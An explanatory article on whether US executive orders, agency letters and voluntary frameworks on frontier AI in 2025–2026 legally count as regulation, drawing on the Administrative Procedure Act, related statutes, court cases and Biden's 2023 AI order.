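# Whether US executive orders on frontier AI count as regulation

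## Orders, rules, guidance and statutes: who can bind an AI company

No US federal statute requires a company to get permission before releasing an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Federal policy on frontier models, meaning the most capable models at a given time, comes mostly from the President and the agencies under him. They act through executive orders, requests, agreements with companies, and powers that Congress granted years ago for other purposes. Since June 2026, lawyers, think tanks and reporters have disagreed about whether any of this amounts to regulation.

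The disagreement took its current form after 2 June 2026, when President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government early access to some models. Under one clause, nothing in the scheme authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company could comply only by withdrawing both models for everyone. On 26 June OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it was launching its new model GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners.

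An order without any licensing requirement came into force, and within four weeks two leading developers had held back models, one under a directive and one on request. The forms in which the US government gives instructions, and who has to obey each, help explain how both could happen.

### Four instruments

Four instruments matter most here.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Whom it binds | What happens to those who disobey | Who can undo it |
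|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, with the President's signature or over his veto | Anyone it covers, companies included | Courts impose the penalties in the statute | Congress, by a later statute; a court, if the statute breaches the Constitution |
| Legislative rule | A federal agency, under power that Congress delegated | Anyone it covers, companies included | The agency enforces the rule, with penalties that come from the statute behind it | The agency, by going through the full procedure again; a court; Congress, with the President's signature or over his veto |
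| Guidance | A federal agency | Nobody outside government, at least on paper | Nothing directly; the agency can act only on the statute or rule that the guidance explains | The agency, at any time; Congress |
| Executive order | The President | Agencies and officials; private parties only where the Constitution or a statute gives the President that power | Officials answer to the President; a company faces a penalty only if a statute supplies one | The same or a later President, by a new order; a court; Congress, where the order rests on power it delegated |

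A policy that a developer must show a new model to the government before releasing it could take each of these forms.

A statute binding AI companies would look something like the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced on 29 September 2025. The Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up an evaluation programme for advanced AI. Developers would have to supply detailed information about a system's training and architecture, among other things. Nobody could deploy an advanced system in interstate or foreign commerce without complying, and the fine would be at least $1,000,000 for each day of a violation. This is effectively a licensing scheme. Congress could lawfully enact something like it, but the bill binds nobody unless it becomes law.

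A statute can also require that a model be evaluated before release without letting the government block the release, so a duty can be fully binding in law and still have little practical effect. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, commented on a proposal that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the Commerce Department, to evaluate each frontier model before release. CAISI could not stop the release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead anyway. The institute objected that such a requirement binds only as far as CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up.

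Congress usually leaves a statute's technical details to an agency, which settles them in a legislative rule. In the running example, those details include which models count, which tests officials run and how many days they get. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte drafted in July 2026, delegates in this way, although its rulemaking provisions concern developers' safety frameworks and the licensing of outside assessors. The bill itself defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, and an Under Secretary of Commerce could raise that threshold by rule but not lower it. The bill also gives the Under Secretary 180 days to write minimum requirements for the safety frameworks. An agency without this kind of grant from Congress cannot write a binding rule.

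Agencies publish guidance to explain themselves without making law. *Guidance Documents*, a bulletin from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies agency procedure, divides guidance into interpretive rules and policy statements. In an interpretive rule, an agency tells the public how it reads a statute or rule. In a policy statement, it tells the public how it intends to use its discretion. In the running example, the Commerce Department might publish a statement that it expects developers to bring new models to CAISI 30 days before release, but a developer that ignored the statement would not be breaking the law.

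An AI company might still hesitate to ignore agency guidance. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* (2021) describes a long-running complaint that agencies treat their own guidance as binding and so avoid the procedure for making rules. A milder complaint is that companies feel pressure to comply even when the agency intends none. Some scholars think the problem is overstated, and have offered empirical research against the charge that agencies use guidance to avoid scrutiny. Courts sometimes decide that a document labeled "guidance" is binding in effect.

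An executive order is a written directive from the President, usually to people who work for him. The Constitution does not mention such orders, and no statute gives a general power to issue them. Kevin Richards, a lawyer at the same research office, explains in *Executive Orders* (2021) that courts give an order legal effect only if it rests on the President's own constitutional powers or on power that Congress has delegated to him. Few orders on domestic matters rest on the Constitution alone.

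The President needs only his authority over his staff to issue an order that applies solely within the government. A clear example is Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026, which instructs agencies to write "super intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence". *What's In A Name?* (2026), a note by the law firm Arnold & Porter, advised companies that the order imposes no obligations on private parties and has no penalty clause.

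An executive order could therefore impose only part of the running example. The President can tell the National Security Agency and other agencies to be ready to test models within 60 days, and Executive Order 14409 contains an instruction much like that. He cannot make OpenAI hand over a model just by signing an order. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026), a legal analysis of the June order, argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing scheme this way, since the order invokes no statute, and that courts would have stopped any attempt. If that is right, the clause disclaiming a licensing requirement is weaker evidence of restraint than it looks, because the order could not have created such a requirement anyway.

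*Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, an NPR report carried by Prairie Public on the day of the signing, ended by saying that any regulations would have to come from Congress. That is about right for a new, general duty to show models to the government, but it leaves out the powers Congress had already granted. Export controls rest on existing statutes and regulations backed by civil and criminal penalties, so the Commerce Department needed no new law or executive order when it sent Anthropic a letter on 12 June.

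### Why an order takes a day and a rule takes months

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 makes rulemaking slow by design. The usual procedure is called notice and comment. According to the Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013), an agency first publishes the proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and identifies the law that lets it act. Anyone may then comment, generally for 30 to 60 days, or for 180 or more if the subject is complex. The agency must answer the major criticisms and base its decision on the evidence it has collected, not on the number of comments for and against. It then publishes the final rule, which generally takes effect at least 30 days later, or at least 60 days later for more important rules.

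Important rules also go through White House review twice, once before the proposal and once before the final text. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025), each review generally ends within 90 days, and a standing executive order recommends at least 60 days for comments. Two full-length reviews and a 60-day comment period take 240 days, and the 60-day delay before the rule takes effect brings the total to 300, not counting drafting time. The White House can work faster, and under the FRONTIER Act it would have to, because the bill requires notice and comment and sets a deadline of 180 days.

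None of this applies to the President. The Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that courts cannot directly review his actions under the APA. An order that John F. Kennedy issued in 1962 requires drafts to go through the budget office and the Attorney General, but Richards found that presidents have skipped this process for significant orders, and that Kennedy's order attaches no consequence to skipping it. Trump could sign Executive Order 14409 and have officials working to its 30-day and 60-day deadlines the next day. Those officials are not exempt from the APA, so someone harmed by an agency carrying out an order can often challenge the agency under it, even when they cannot challenge the order itself.

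Agencies can sometimes act more quickly. If an agency can show "good cause", such as an emergency that threatens public safety, it may issue a rule with immediate effect and take comments afterwards. It may also notify every affected party directly. The Office of the Federal Register describes this option as mostly for rules that affect a few known companies, so it might suit frontier AI, which has only a handful of developers. In both cases, the agency still needs a statute that authorizes the rule.

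Executive orders are faster to issue than rules but less permanent. A President can repeal an order by signing another one, while an agency that wants to repeal a rule has to go through notice and comment again. Between 1992 and 2009, four presidents in succession imposed, revoked, restored and again revoked a requirement that federal contractors post a notice about union membership. A developer that spends a year or more building a model has reason to care how easily an order can be reversed. While complying with the June directive, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent and fair statutory process.

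### October 2023 to December 2026

- 30 October 2023: President Joe Biden signs an executive order on AI that places some requirements on AI and cloud companies.
- 20 January 2025: Trump revokes Biden's order on his first day back in office.
- 20 March 2026: The White House releases a set of proposals for AI legislation, which Trump had commissioned by executive order in December 2025, as Reason's *Trump Just Released a Framework To Govern AI* (2026) recounts.
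- April 2026: Anthropic restricts access to its Mythos Preview model because of the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws.
- 2 June 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409, having put off signing a broader version on 21 May, as Mitchell reported in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026).
- 12 June 2026: The Commerce Department issues its export control directive, and Anthropic withdraws Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
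- 26 June 2026: OpenAI limits the launch of GPT-5.6 after what Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes as the first government request of its kind to an American AI company.
- Early August 2026: The administration finalises the voluntary framework that the June order called for, and a White House official confirms this without giving details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.
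- 29 September 2026: Trump and the leaders of six technology companies sign the Accord, a set of voluntary commitments on controls and audits for frontier models.
- 3 December 2026: Officials and the signatories agree on first deadlines under the Accord, at the end of December and the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

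### Three questions that the dispute mixes

People who disagree about whether these measures are regulation are often answering different questions. The legal question is whether a company that refuses to comply breaks the law. That depends on how the APA defines a "rule" and on how courts treat commands that go by another name. Executive Order 14409, taken alone, requires nothing of developers. The framework that officials wrote under it is harder to classify, because the administration had not released the text when Conner published *The Many Open Questions* (2026) in October. Its secrecy counts against calling it a rule, since agencies generally cannot enforce a rule they have not published, according to the Office of the Federal Register's outline of the APA. The directive to Anthropic, whatever its label, was a legal command.

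Others ask whether the measures work as regulation in practice, judging by whether developers wait for the government's approval before they release a model. Adam Conner argues that they now do in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), written for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. He grants that no single step created a licensing regime but contends that the steps add up to one. His evidence is the action against Anthropic, OpenAI's limited launch two weeks later, and a report on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the green light for a broad launch. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, agrees despite that group's quite different politics. Its author had called the order a de facto licensing regime when Trump signed it, and thought the events of June had proved the point.

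This case is weakest on motive. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI presented its own situation as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's, but said it did not want such access to become the long-term default. Conner is certain that OpenAI had taken note of Anthropic's treatment, which seems likely. But the record covers only two companies in one month, and nobody outside the talks knows what the government would have done if OpenAI had refused.

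What politicians call the orders is poor evidence of their effect in law or practice. Some officials had publicly compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines before they go on sale. Tech Policy Press pointed out that both the May draft and the June order expressly ruled this out. The signed text opens with a refusal to stifle innovation through "overly burdensome regulation". Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026), a newsletter of 18 June, described a "shadow AI policy" that shapes the industry case by case, outside formal rulemaking, and that the administration may not call regulation. The administration has made opposition to AI regulation central to its programme, so it has good reason to avoid the word whatever its measures do, and its opponents have equally good reason to use it.

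There is also a case for dropping the question altogether. The Just Security analysis argues that government always shapes markets somehow, so calling the order a step toward regulation hides what matters, which is who gains power from the arrangement. On that view, a voluntary scheme that the White House designs with a few large developers could entrench those developers more firmly than a public rule would. This is a good argument about practice, but the legal question still matters because the answer determines what the government can do to a company that refuses.

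## The legal tests for what counts as a regulation

US law has no single definition of a regulation. Congress and successive presidents have written several, each to decide when a particular procedure applies, so the same document can be a rule for one purpose and not for another. Four of these definitions are relevant to frontier AI. The one in the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) helps decide whether an agency must take public comments. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 gives Congress a quick way to cancel anything the Act defines as a rule. Executive Order 12866, which President Bill Clinton signed in 1993, requires agencies to send important regulations to the White House for review before publication. Executive Order 14192, which Trump signed in January 2025, requires agencies to find ten old regulations to repeal for each new one.

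### Four definitions

Section 551(4) of the *Administrative Procedure Act* (APA), as published by the National Archives, defines a rule as an agency statement "of general or particular applicability and future effect" that serves to implement, interpret or prescribe law or policy, or that describes how the agency is organised and works. Under this definition, a rule need not bind anyone and may concern a single company. Guidance is therefore a rule under the APA, although it is not a legislative rule.

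Section 553, also in the National Archives text, does most of the narrowing. An agency can skip notice and comment for:

- anything that involves a military or foreign affairs function of the United States;
- matters of agency management or personnel, or of public property, loans, grants, benefits or contracts;
- interpretive rules, general statements of policy, and rules about its own organisation or procedure;
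- cases where it finds good cause, meaning that notice and comment would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest.

A document under one of these exemptions is still a rule. The agency just owes the public less procedure in making it.

The APA usually classes decisions about particular cases as "orders" rather than rules. These are unrelated to executive orders. An APA order is an agency's final disposition of any matter other than rulemaking, including licensing. A "license" includes any agency permit, approval "or other form of permission". If a developer legally needed an official's approval before releasing a model, that approval would be a licence under the APA, whatever officials called it. The go-ahead that OpenAI reportedly received for GPT-5.6 in July is harder to classify, because no known law required OpenAI to wait for one.

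The Congressional Review Act uses the APA definition of a rule, with three exceptions. Section 804, in the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, excludes rules of "particular applicability", rules about agency management or personnel, and procedural rules that do not substantially affect the rights or obligations of outsiders. The Act has no exemption for guidance, military functions or contracts, so a general policy statement may still have to go to Congress even if it needed no public comment. Congress can then use fast-track procedures to pass a resolution of disapproval, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act* explains, though the President can veto it. A company can do little if an agency fails to report a rule, because section 805 bars judicial review of any "determination, finding, action, or omission" under the Act.

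Executive Order 12866 has the narrowest definition of the four. The 1993 text, reproduced in *Executive Order #12866* by the health department's planning office (ASPE), covers only agency statements of general applicability that the agency intends to have "the force and effect of law". It excludes military and foreign affairs rules, except for procurement regulations and regulations on importing or exporting "non-defense articles and services". Both exceptions fit AI policy well. A general rule on the export of AI models would therefore go to the White House for review if the models were not defence articles and the rule was significant. Lawyers could argue either way about whether a model that the National Security Agency (NSA) has singled out for its hacking ability is "non-defense".

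Executive Order 14192, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (Federal Register, 2025), defines regulation more broadly. Section 5 covers statements of particular applicability. It also lists memoranda, administrative orders, guidance documents, policy statements and interagency agreements, whether or not the agency followed the APA in issuing them. In the order's opening section, the president complains that businesses have to piece together their obligations from documents like these. By this definition, the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic on 12 June 2026 was a regulation, unless an exemption applies.

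Trump's order defines regulation very widely, but its exemptions are also broad. They cover regulations issued with respect to a military, national security, homeland security, foreign affairs or immigration function, with no exception for exports or procurement. The director of the White House budget office can exempt anything else, and must do so if the President's chief of staff or deputy chief of staff for policy requests it.

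On paper, at least, agencies must qualify for the national security exemption. Jeffrey Clark, then acting head of the budget office's regulatory review arm, narrowed it in a March 2025 memorandum to agencies, *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (Clark, 2025). Under the memorandum, an agency must first show through a benefit-cost analysis that national or homeland security is the regulation's "primary direct benefit". For a legislative rule, the review office must also agree that the agency has good cause to skip notice and comment. For guidance and other documents, the review office must agree that applying the ten-for-one policy would be impracticable or against the public interest.

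Clark also limited the policy to significant measures that impose some net cost. Significant measures include those with an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more and those that raise novel legal or policy issues. It would be hard to deny that a scheme for testing frontier models raises such issues. An administrative order also counts if it works like a significant regulation. Clark gives the example of federal public health orders, which can count even when they are not rules under the APA.

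His memorandum covers only the ten-for-one section of the order. A separate section bars an agency from issuing a regulation that is not on the government's latest published agenda of planned rules, unless the budget director approves it in writing beforehand. A letter or framework that did not qualify for an exemption would seem to need that approval too. Outsiders cannot enforce these requirements, because the order says it creates no right that a party could assert in court. Only the administration can therefore apply the order's definition of a regulation, which is the definition most favourable to those who call the June measures regulation.

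The Regulatory Flexibility Act makes agencies consider how their rules affect small businesses. It defines a rule mainly as one for which the agency publishes a notice of proposed rulemaking (U.S. Code, 2010), so an agency that lawfully skips the notice does not have to follow the Act either. Another deregulation order, which the White House issued in February 2025, uses Executive Order 12866's definition of "regulatory action" and adds guidance documents to it.

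### Why a presidential order is not an APA rule

The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the APA does not cover the President. The statute applies to each "authority of the Government of the United States", and its list of exceptions includes Congress and the courts but not the President. Read literally, it could include him, but out of respect for the separation of powers, the Court would not apply it to him when it did not mention him. Massachusetts had sued after it lost a seat in the House of Representatives because officials credited 922,819 military personnel overseas to their home states in the 1990 census. The Court held that the Commerce Secretary's census report was not a final action, because the President could still have her revise it before he sent the figures to Congress, and that the President's own step was not subject to the APA.

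The Court applied this reasoning two years later in *Dalton v. Specter* (1994). Opponents of closing the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard argued that the Defense Secretary and a base-closure commission had violated statutory procedures, partly by holding closed meetings. They lost because the Secretary's and commission's recommendations had no direct consequence until the President approved them, and the President is not an agency. *Franklin* had allowed constitutional challenges to a President's actions, but the Court held that alleging that he exceeded a statute does not by itself raise a constitutional claim. Courts do not review decisions that Congress leaves to the President's discretion.

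Some scholars object to this result. *Constraining the Statutory President*, an article in the Washington University Law Review, points out that the APA does not apply to the President even when his power comes only from a statute. An agency using the same kind of power to bind the public would have to give notice, consider comments and explain its decision.

The President's exemption from the APA does not extend to the agencies that carry out his orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Can a President Amend Regulations by Executive Order?* (2018) examined an order in which Trump rewrote three published regulations on hiring administrative law judges. He apparently did not have to follow the APA when he signed it, but the federal personnel office did when it amended other rules to match. The same would probably be true of any agency to which a President delegates his rulemaking power.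 The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, has limited *Franklin* to cases where the President is responsible for the last step before an action directly affects someone.

Executive Order 14409 leaves that last step to agencies rather than the President. The NSA's director determines which models are "covered", and officials from the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security design the voluntary framework with developers. *Franklin* does not protect these agency actions, but the exemption for military functions might. Ropes & Gray's analysis, *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), notes that an intelligence agency, not a civilian body, makes the final decision on each model. Since the NSA is part of the Department of War, there is a strong case that the exemption covers its classified threshold. The case is weaker for terms about developers'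 intellectual property or about which private organisations get early access.

### How courts tell a legislative rule from guidance

Companies that dislike a guidance document often sue, arguing that it is really a legislative rule. Judges consider the document's legal effect, its wording, and how the agency later uses it. If the companies win, the court will usually set the document aside because the agency skipped notice and comment.

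A much-used test of legal effect comes from the D.C. Circuit's *American Min. Congress v. Mine Safety & Health Admin* (1993). Mine operators had a duty to report occupational illnesses, and the mine safety agency sent out policy letters telling them that certain chest X-ray readings counted as a diagnosis. The court found the letters to be interpretive, because the duty to report already existed. LexPlug's *American Mining Congress v. Mine Safety & Health Administration*, a summary for law students, sets out the four questions that the court used, which in plainer words are:

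1. Without the document, would the agency lack a legal basis for enforcement?
2. Did the agency publish it in the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of rules in force?
3. Did the agency explicitly invoke its power to make law?
4. Does the document amend an earlier legislative rule?

A "yes" to any of these questions is enough to make the document a legislative rule. For the voluntary framework, the question about enforcement would probably be decisive. No statute obliges developers to show their models to the government, so if officials penalised a company for breaking the framework's terms, the framework would be the only source of the duty. A court would then have good reason to call it a legislative rule. The military exemption could excuse the agencies from taking comments, but the rule would still need a statute authorising it.

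In *Appalachian Power Co. v. EPA*, the D.C. Circuit considered both the wording of an agency's guidance and how the agency used it. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had released the guidance in 1998 to address how often industrial plants with air pollution permits must monitor their emissions. The judges treated its closing disclaimer of any binding effect as boilerplate, because the rest of the document read like commands and the agency was leading companies and state officials to believe that permits would be invalid unless they complied. The court set the guidance aside because it had broadened a 1992 rule, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Appalachian Power Co. v. EPA* (2000). In a passage quoted in a notice by NACWA, an association of clean water agencies, the opinion describes agencies issuing more and more circulars and memoranda until "Law is made, without notice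 and comment, without public participation".

Courts blocked a much larger programme over the same issue in 2015. President Barack Obama's administration had planned to let millions of undocumented parents of citizens and lawful residents stay temporarily under a programme known as DAPA, which Homeland Security Secretary Jeh Johnson announced in a memorandum to his staff. Texas and other states sued. Under the memorandum, officers were to judge each case individually, but the courts doubted that they would because of how officers had handled an earlier programme of the same type. The appeals court upheld an order blocking DAPA, mainly for lack of notice and comment, and the Supreme Court left that ruling in place by a tied vote in 2016. *Policing Executive Teamwork*, a law journal article, suggests that the result might have been different if Obama had announced the plan on his own letterhead,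 because of *Franklin*. If so, who signs a document can matter more than what is in it, although a President still needs some power of his own to act.

These cases make the disclaimer in Executive Order 14409 less useful to the government than it may look. To decide whether the framework is binding, a court would consider whether officials treat the early-access period of up to 30 days as compulsory, and what happens to developers who stay out. Before reaching that question, it would need a final agency action and a plaintiff with standing. OpenAI's limited launch in June 2026 is only indirect evidence of how officials apply the framework, because the company was responding to a request made before they finished the framework in August.

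### The definitions applied to four AI measures

The table covers the order, the framework, the kind of letter Anthropic received, and a clause in one AI company's contract with an agency.

| Measure | APA | Congressional Review Act | Executive Order 12866 | Executive Order 14192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Not a rule: the President is not an agency | Not a rule: the Act uses the APA's meaning of "agency" | Not a regulation: the definition covers statements by agencies, and the President issued this one | Not a regulation, for the same reason |
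| Voluntary framework | Probably a rule in the broad sense, since agencies made it to carry out a policy; unknown whether it needed notice and comment | Unknown: a rule if it is general and substantially affects developers, but not if it consists of agreements with named companies | Probably not a regulation, if the agencies do not intend it to have the force of law | Probably within the definition; an exemption for national security is likely but unconfirmed |
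| Letter to one company | Either a rule of particular applicability or an APA order, though export control law has its own exemption from most of the APA | Not a rule: it applies to one company | Not a regulation: it lacks general applicability | Within the definition; an exemption for national security is likely |
| Clause in one contract | Doubtful as a rule, and contracts are exempt from notice and comment anyway | Not a rule: it applies to one company | Not a regulation: it lacks general applicability | Doubtful: it would have to work like a significant regulation |

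Whether a measure counts as a regulation depends largely on whether it applies generally. If the Commerce Department had issued the restriction in its letter as a regulation for every developer of comparable models, the Congressional Review Act would have covered it. Executive Order 12866 probably would have too, as long as the models were not defence articles. The department avoided both by writing to one company, although a regulation would have had the same effect on that company. Officials may have chosen a letter for that reason, but a wish to act quickly would explain the choice equally well.

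Similarly, a clause negotiated for one contract hardly counts as a regulation under any of these definitions, but a standard clause that an agency requires in all its AI contracts is a statement of general applicability. The APA would still exempt it from notice and comment as a matter relating to contracts. The Congressional Review Act has no such exemption, and Executive Order 12866 expressly keeps procurement regulations within White House review. Other laws limit what a President can demand of contractors by order.

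The framework is the only measure that nobody outside the government and the participating companies can confidently classify. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes earlier agreements in which Anthropic and OpenAI each gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology access to major new models before and after release. If the framework is a set of agreements like these, the Congressional Review Act may not apply to it, and the agencies could also rely on the APA's exemption for contracts. If it is a single document with terms for any developer that joins, both arguments are weaker. Even then, a reader would need the exact wording to tell whether a developer can leave after joining, and whether "voluntary" describes only the decision to join or every later step as well. Under Executive Order 14192, a reader would also need the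 missing benefit-cost analysis that Clark's memorandum requires, if officials ever prepared one.

Secrecy alone does not exempt a rule from notice and comment, and a military rule can be exempt even if nothing in it is secret. In 1973 the Administrative Conference of the United States recommended limiting the military and foreign affairs exemption to matters that an executive order specifically requires agencies to keep secret. Congress never made the change. If it had, the NSA could still have set its classified threshold without public comment, but any binding terms in the unclassified part of the framework would have needed another exemption.

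## What a President can require of AI developers, and Biden's 2023 order

A measure can fit every definition of a regulation and still fail in court because the President had no power to impose it. The leading case on that power arose during the Korean War. On 8 April 1952 President Harry Truman, expecting a strike to halt steel production, ordered the Commerce Secretary to seize and run most of the country's steel mills. He cited no specific statute and relied in general terms on his powers under the Constitution and the laws, according to Justia's legal commentary *Presidential Action in the Domain of Congress*. The steel companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them 6–3. The National Constitution Center's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* explains that Truman lost because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him authority to take the mills.

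Judges and presidents still cite the separate opinion that Justice Robert Jackson wrote in that case. Jackson (1952), in *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, sorted a President's actions by what Congress had done about the subject:

- If Congress has authorised the action, expressly or by implication, the President has his own powers plus everything Congress can delegate. Anyone who challenges him faces a heavy burden.
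- If Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority, the President has only his own powers. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", because the President and Congress may share the authority or nobody may be sure who holds it.
- If the action goes against the will of Congress, the President has only his own powers minus any that Congress has over the matter. He will usually lose.

Truman lost on the last of these tests because Congress had already passed laws on when the government could take over private plants, and he had used none of them. Congress has passed no law either way on reviewing AI models before release, so an order that made every developer submit models for such a review would fall in the twilight zone, where Jackson thought the outcome would depend more on the pressure of events than on theory. Even there, a President needs some power of his own, and the Constitution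 gives the power to regulate commerce to Congress.

Jackson also observed that a President can often win, as a political leader, "what he cannot command under the Constitution". Presidents rely on this influence when they make requests of AI companies.

### The duties in Executive Order 14110

In Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden did command AI companies, and he named the statutes he was relying on. Chilson (2024), in *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, counted nearly 20,000 words and 136 deliverables for agencies in the order, and ranked it the third-longest executive order in American history. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, was testifying against the order. He objected mainly to section 4.2, but accepted that much of the order was lawful because it concerned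 the government's own use of AI or asked agencies to gather information.

In that section, which the Federal Register (2023) published two days later, Biden gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from companies. He invoked the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the President direct private industry for national defence. The reporting requirement applied to anyone developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", meaning a large general-purpose model that could do well at seriously dangerous tasks, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. It also applied to anyone with a very large computing cluster.

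Whether a model fits that description could be disputed, so the order also set numerical thresholds, which applied until the Commerce Department wrote its own. A model counted if its developer used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train it, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. A cluster counted if its machines sat in one data centre, had network links of over 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second. At full speed, a cluster of exactly that size would take about eleven and a half days to reach 10²⁶ operations. *The AI Executive Order*, an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, puts the top speed of Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip at the time, at 1,979 trillion operations per second, so about 50,000 of the chips would reach the cluster threshold.

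Cluster owners had to report where their clusters were and how much computing power each had. Developers had to report:

- training runs under way or planned, and how they protected them from physical and cyber threats;
- who owned and held the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and how they protected those;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model fail or do harm, and what the company had done in response. The tests in question covered biological weapons, software flaws, influence over events, and whether a model could copy itself.

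Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology issued guidance on testing, Biden's 2023 order required companies to report only the tests they had already chosen to run. Reporting was compulsory and had to happen "on an ongoing basis", but no deadline was tied to a release and nothing in section 4.2 let officials delay a model, so developers still chose the release date. Some descriptions of the order are broader than its text. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, says it required developers to test models and share the results before release, and twenty state attorneys general, in a letter that Chilson quotes, also thought it required companies to "conduct various tests". The June 2026 order, by contrast, places no obligations on developers but provides for government involvement before release.

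Section 4.2 also contained a provision on cloud computing, which Biden based on a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. IEEPA lets a President who has declared a national emergency over a foreign threat control transactions in which foreigners have an interest. Biden relied on an emergency declared in 2015 over foreign cyberattacks. He told the Commerce Secretary to propose regulations under which American cloud companies would report any foreign customer who trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The companies would also have to make foreign resellers check their customers' identities, and cut off any that did not pass on the same information. Because Biden asked only for proposed regulations, cloud companies had no obligations under this provision until the Commerce Department finished a rulemaking.

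### One survey and an unfinished rule

The department moved faster on developers. On 26 January 2024, two days before Biden's deadline, its Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. The bureau disclosed the survey on 11 September 2024 in a Federal Register (2024) notice proposing a rule to make the reporting regular.

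Under the proposal, a company would email the bureau every quarter about any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including those it planned for the next six months. The bureau would reply with detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to fix an incomplete answer and seven days to answer follow-up questions. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop. The bureau kept the training threshold but raised the network speed threshold for clusters to 300 gigabits per second. It expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the thresholds and estimated that reporting would take them a total of 5,000 hours a year, roughly the time of two or three full-time employees.

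The bureau took comments for 30 days and classed the proposal as a "significant regulatory action" under Executive Order 12866. The Biden administration thus accepted that it was regulating, and the main dispute was whether Congress had authorized it to do so.

The rule was still unfinished in mid-November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies. On 20 January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's order in one line of Executive Order 14148, which the legal reference site CounselStack cites in its notes to the U.S. Code. PPC Land quotes his administration's objection to "onerous and unnecessary government control over the development of AI". Within days Trump signed another order directing officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order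 (Federal Register, 2025). Since the department had only proposed its reporting rule, the new administration could drop it without notice and comment.

In its notice, the department described only one use of the reporting duty, the January 2024 survey, and no court appears to have ruled on whether companies had to answer it. Several leading developers had made voluntary safety commitments to Biden's White House in July 2023, which may help explain why none of them contested the survey.

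### Regulation without Congress

Politicians objected before the first deadline had passed. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told reporters, "There's not a national emergency" (Politico, *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order*, 2024). The administration replied that AI threatened national security enough to justify using the DPA. In March 2024 a House subcommittee held a hearing titled "White House Overreach on AI". The opening speaker praised Congress for not having authorised separate rules for AI and accused Biden of imposing them anyway (U.S. House of Representatives transcript). Jennifer Huddleston (2024), who testified alongside Chilson, called the use of the DPA the order's most notable overreach. The foundation arm of Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group, complained that emergency powers should be temporary and that nobody could tell when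 these would end. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the full committee was divided over whether the order was illegal.

Chilson made the most detailed legal case against the order. He argued that there was no emergency, that the Constitution gives lawmaking power to Congress, and that the DPA exists to increase production, but Biden was using it to demand confidential documents from companies that might not even sell to the government.

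The argument about emergencies is weak because the DPA covers preparation for defence needs "during peacetime, graduated mobilization, and national emergency", a passage that Ashley Mehra, a critic of Biden's order, quotes in *Executive Orders on AI* (2025). The constitutional argument depends entirely on what the DPA allows. If the Act covers the reports, Biden was acting with Congress's authority, which is the strongest of Jackson's positions. Chilson pointed to 78 AI bills then before Congress, but a pending bill does not take away a power Congress has already granted.

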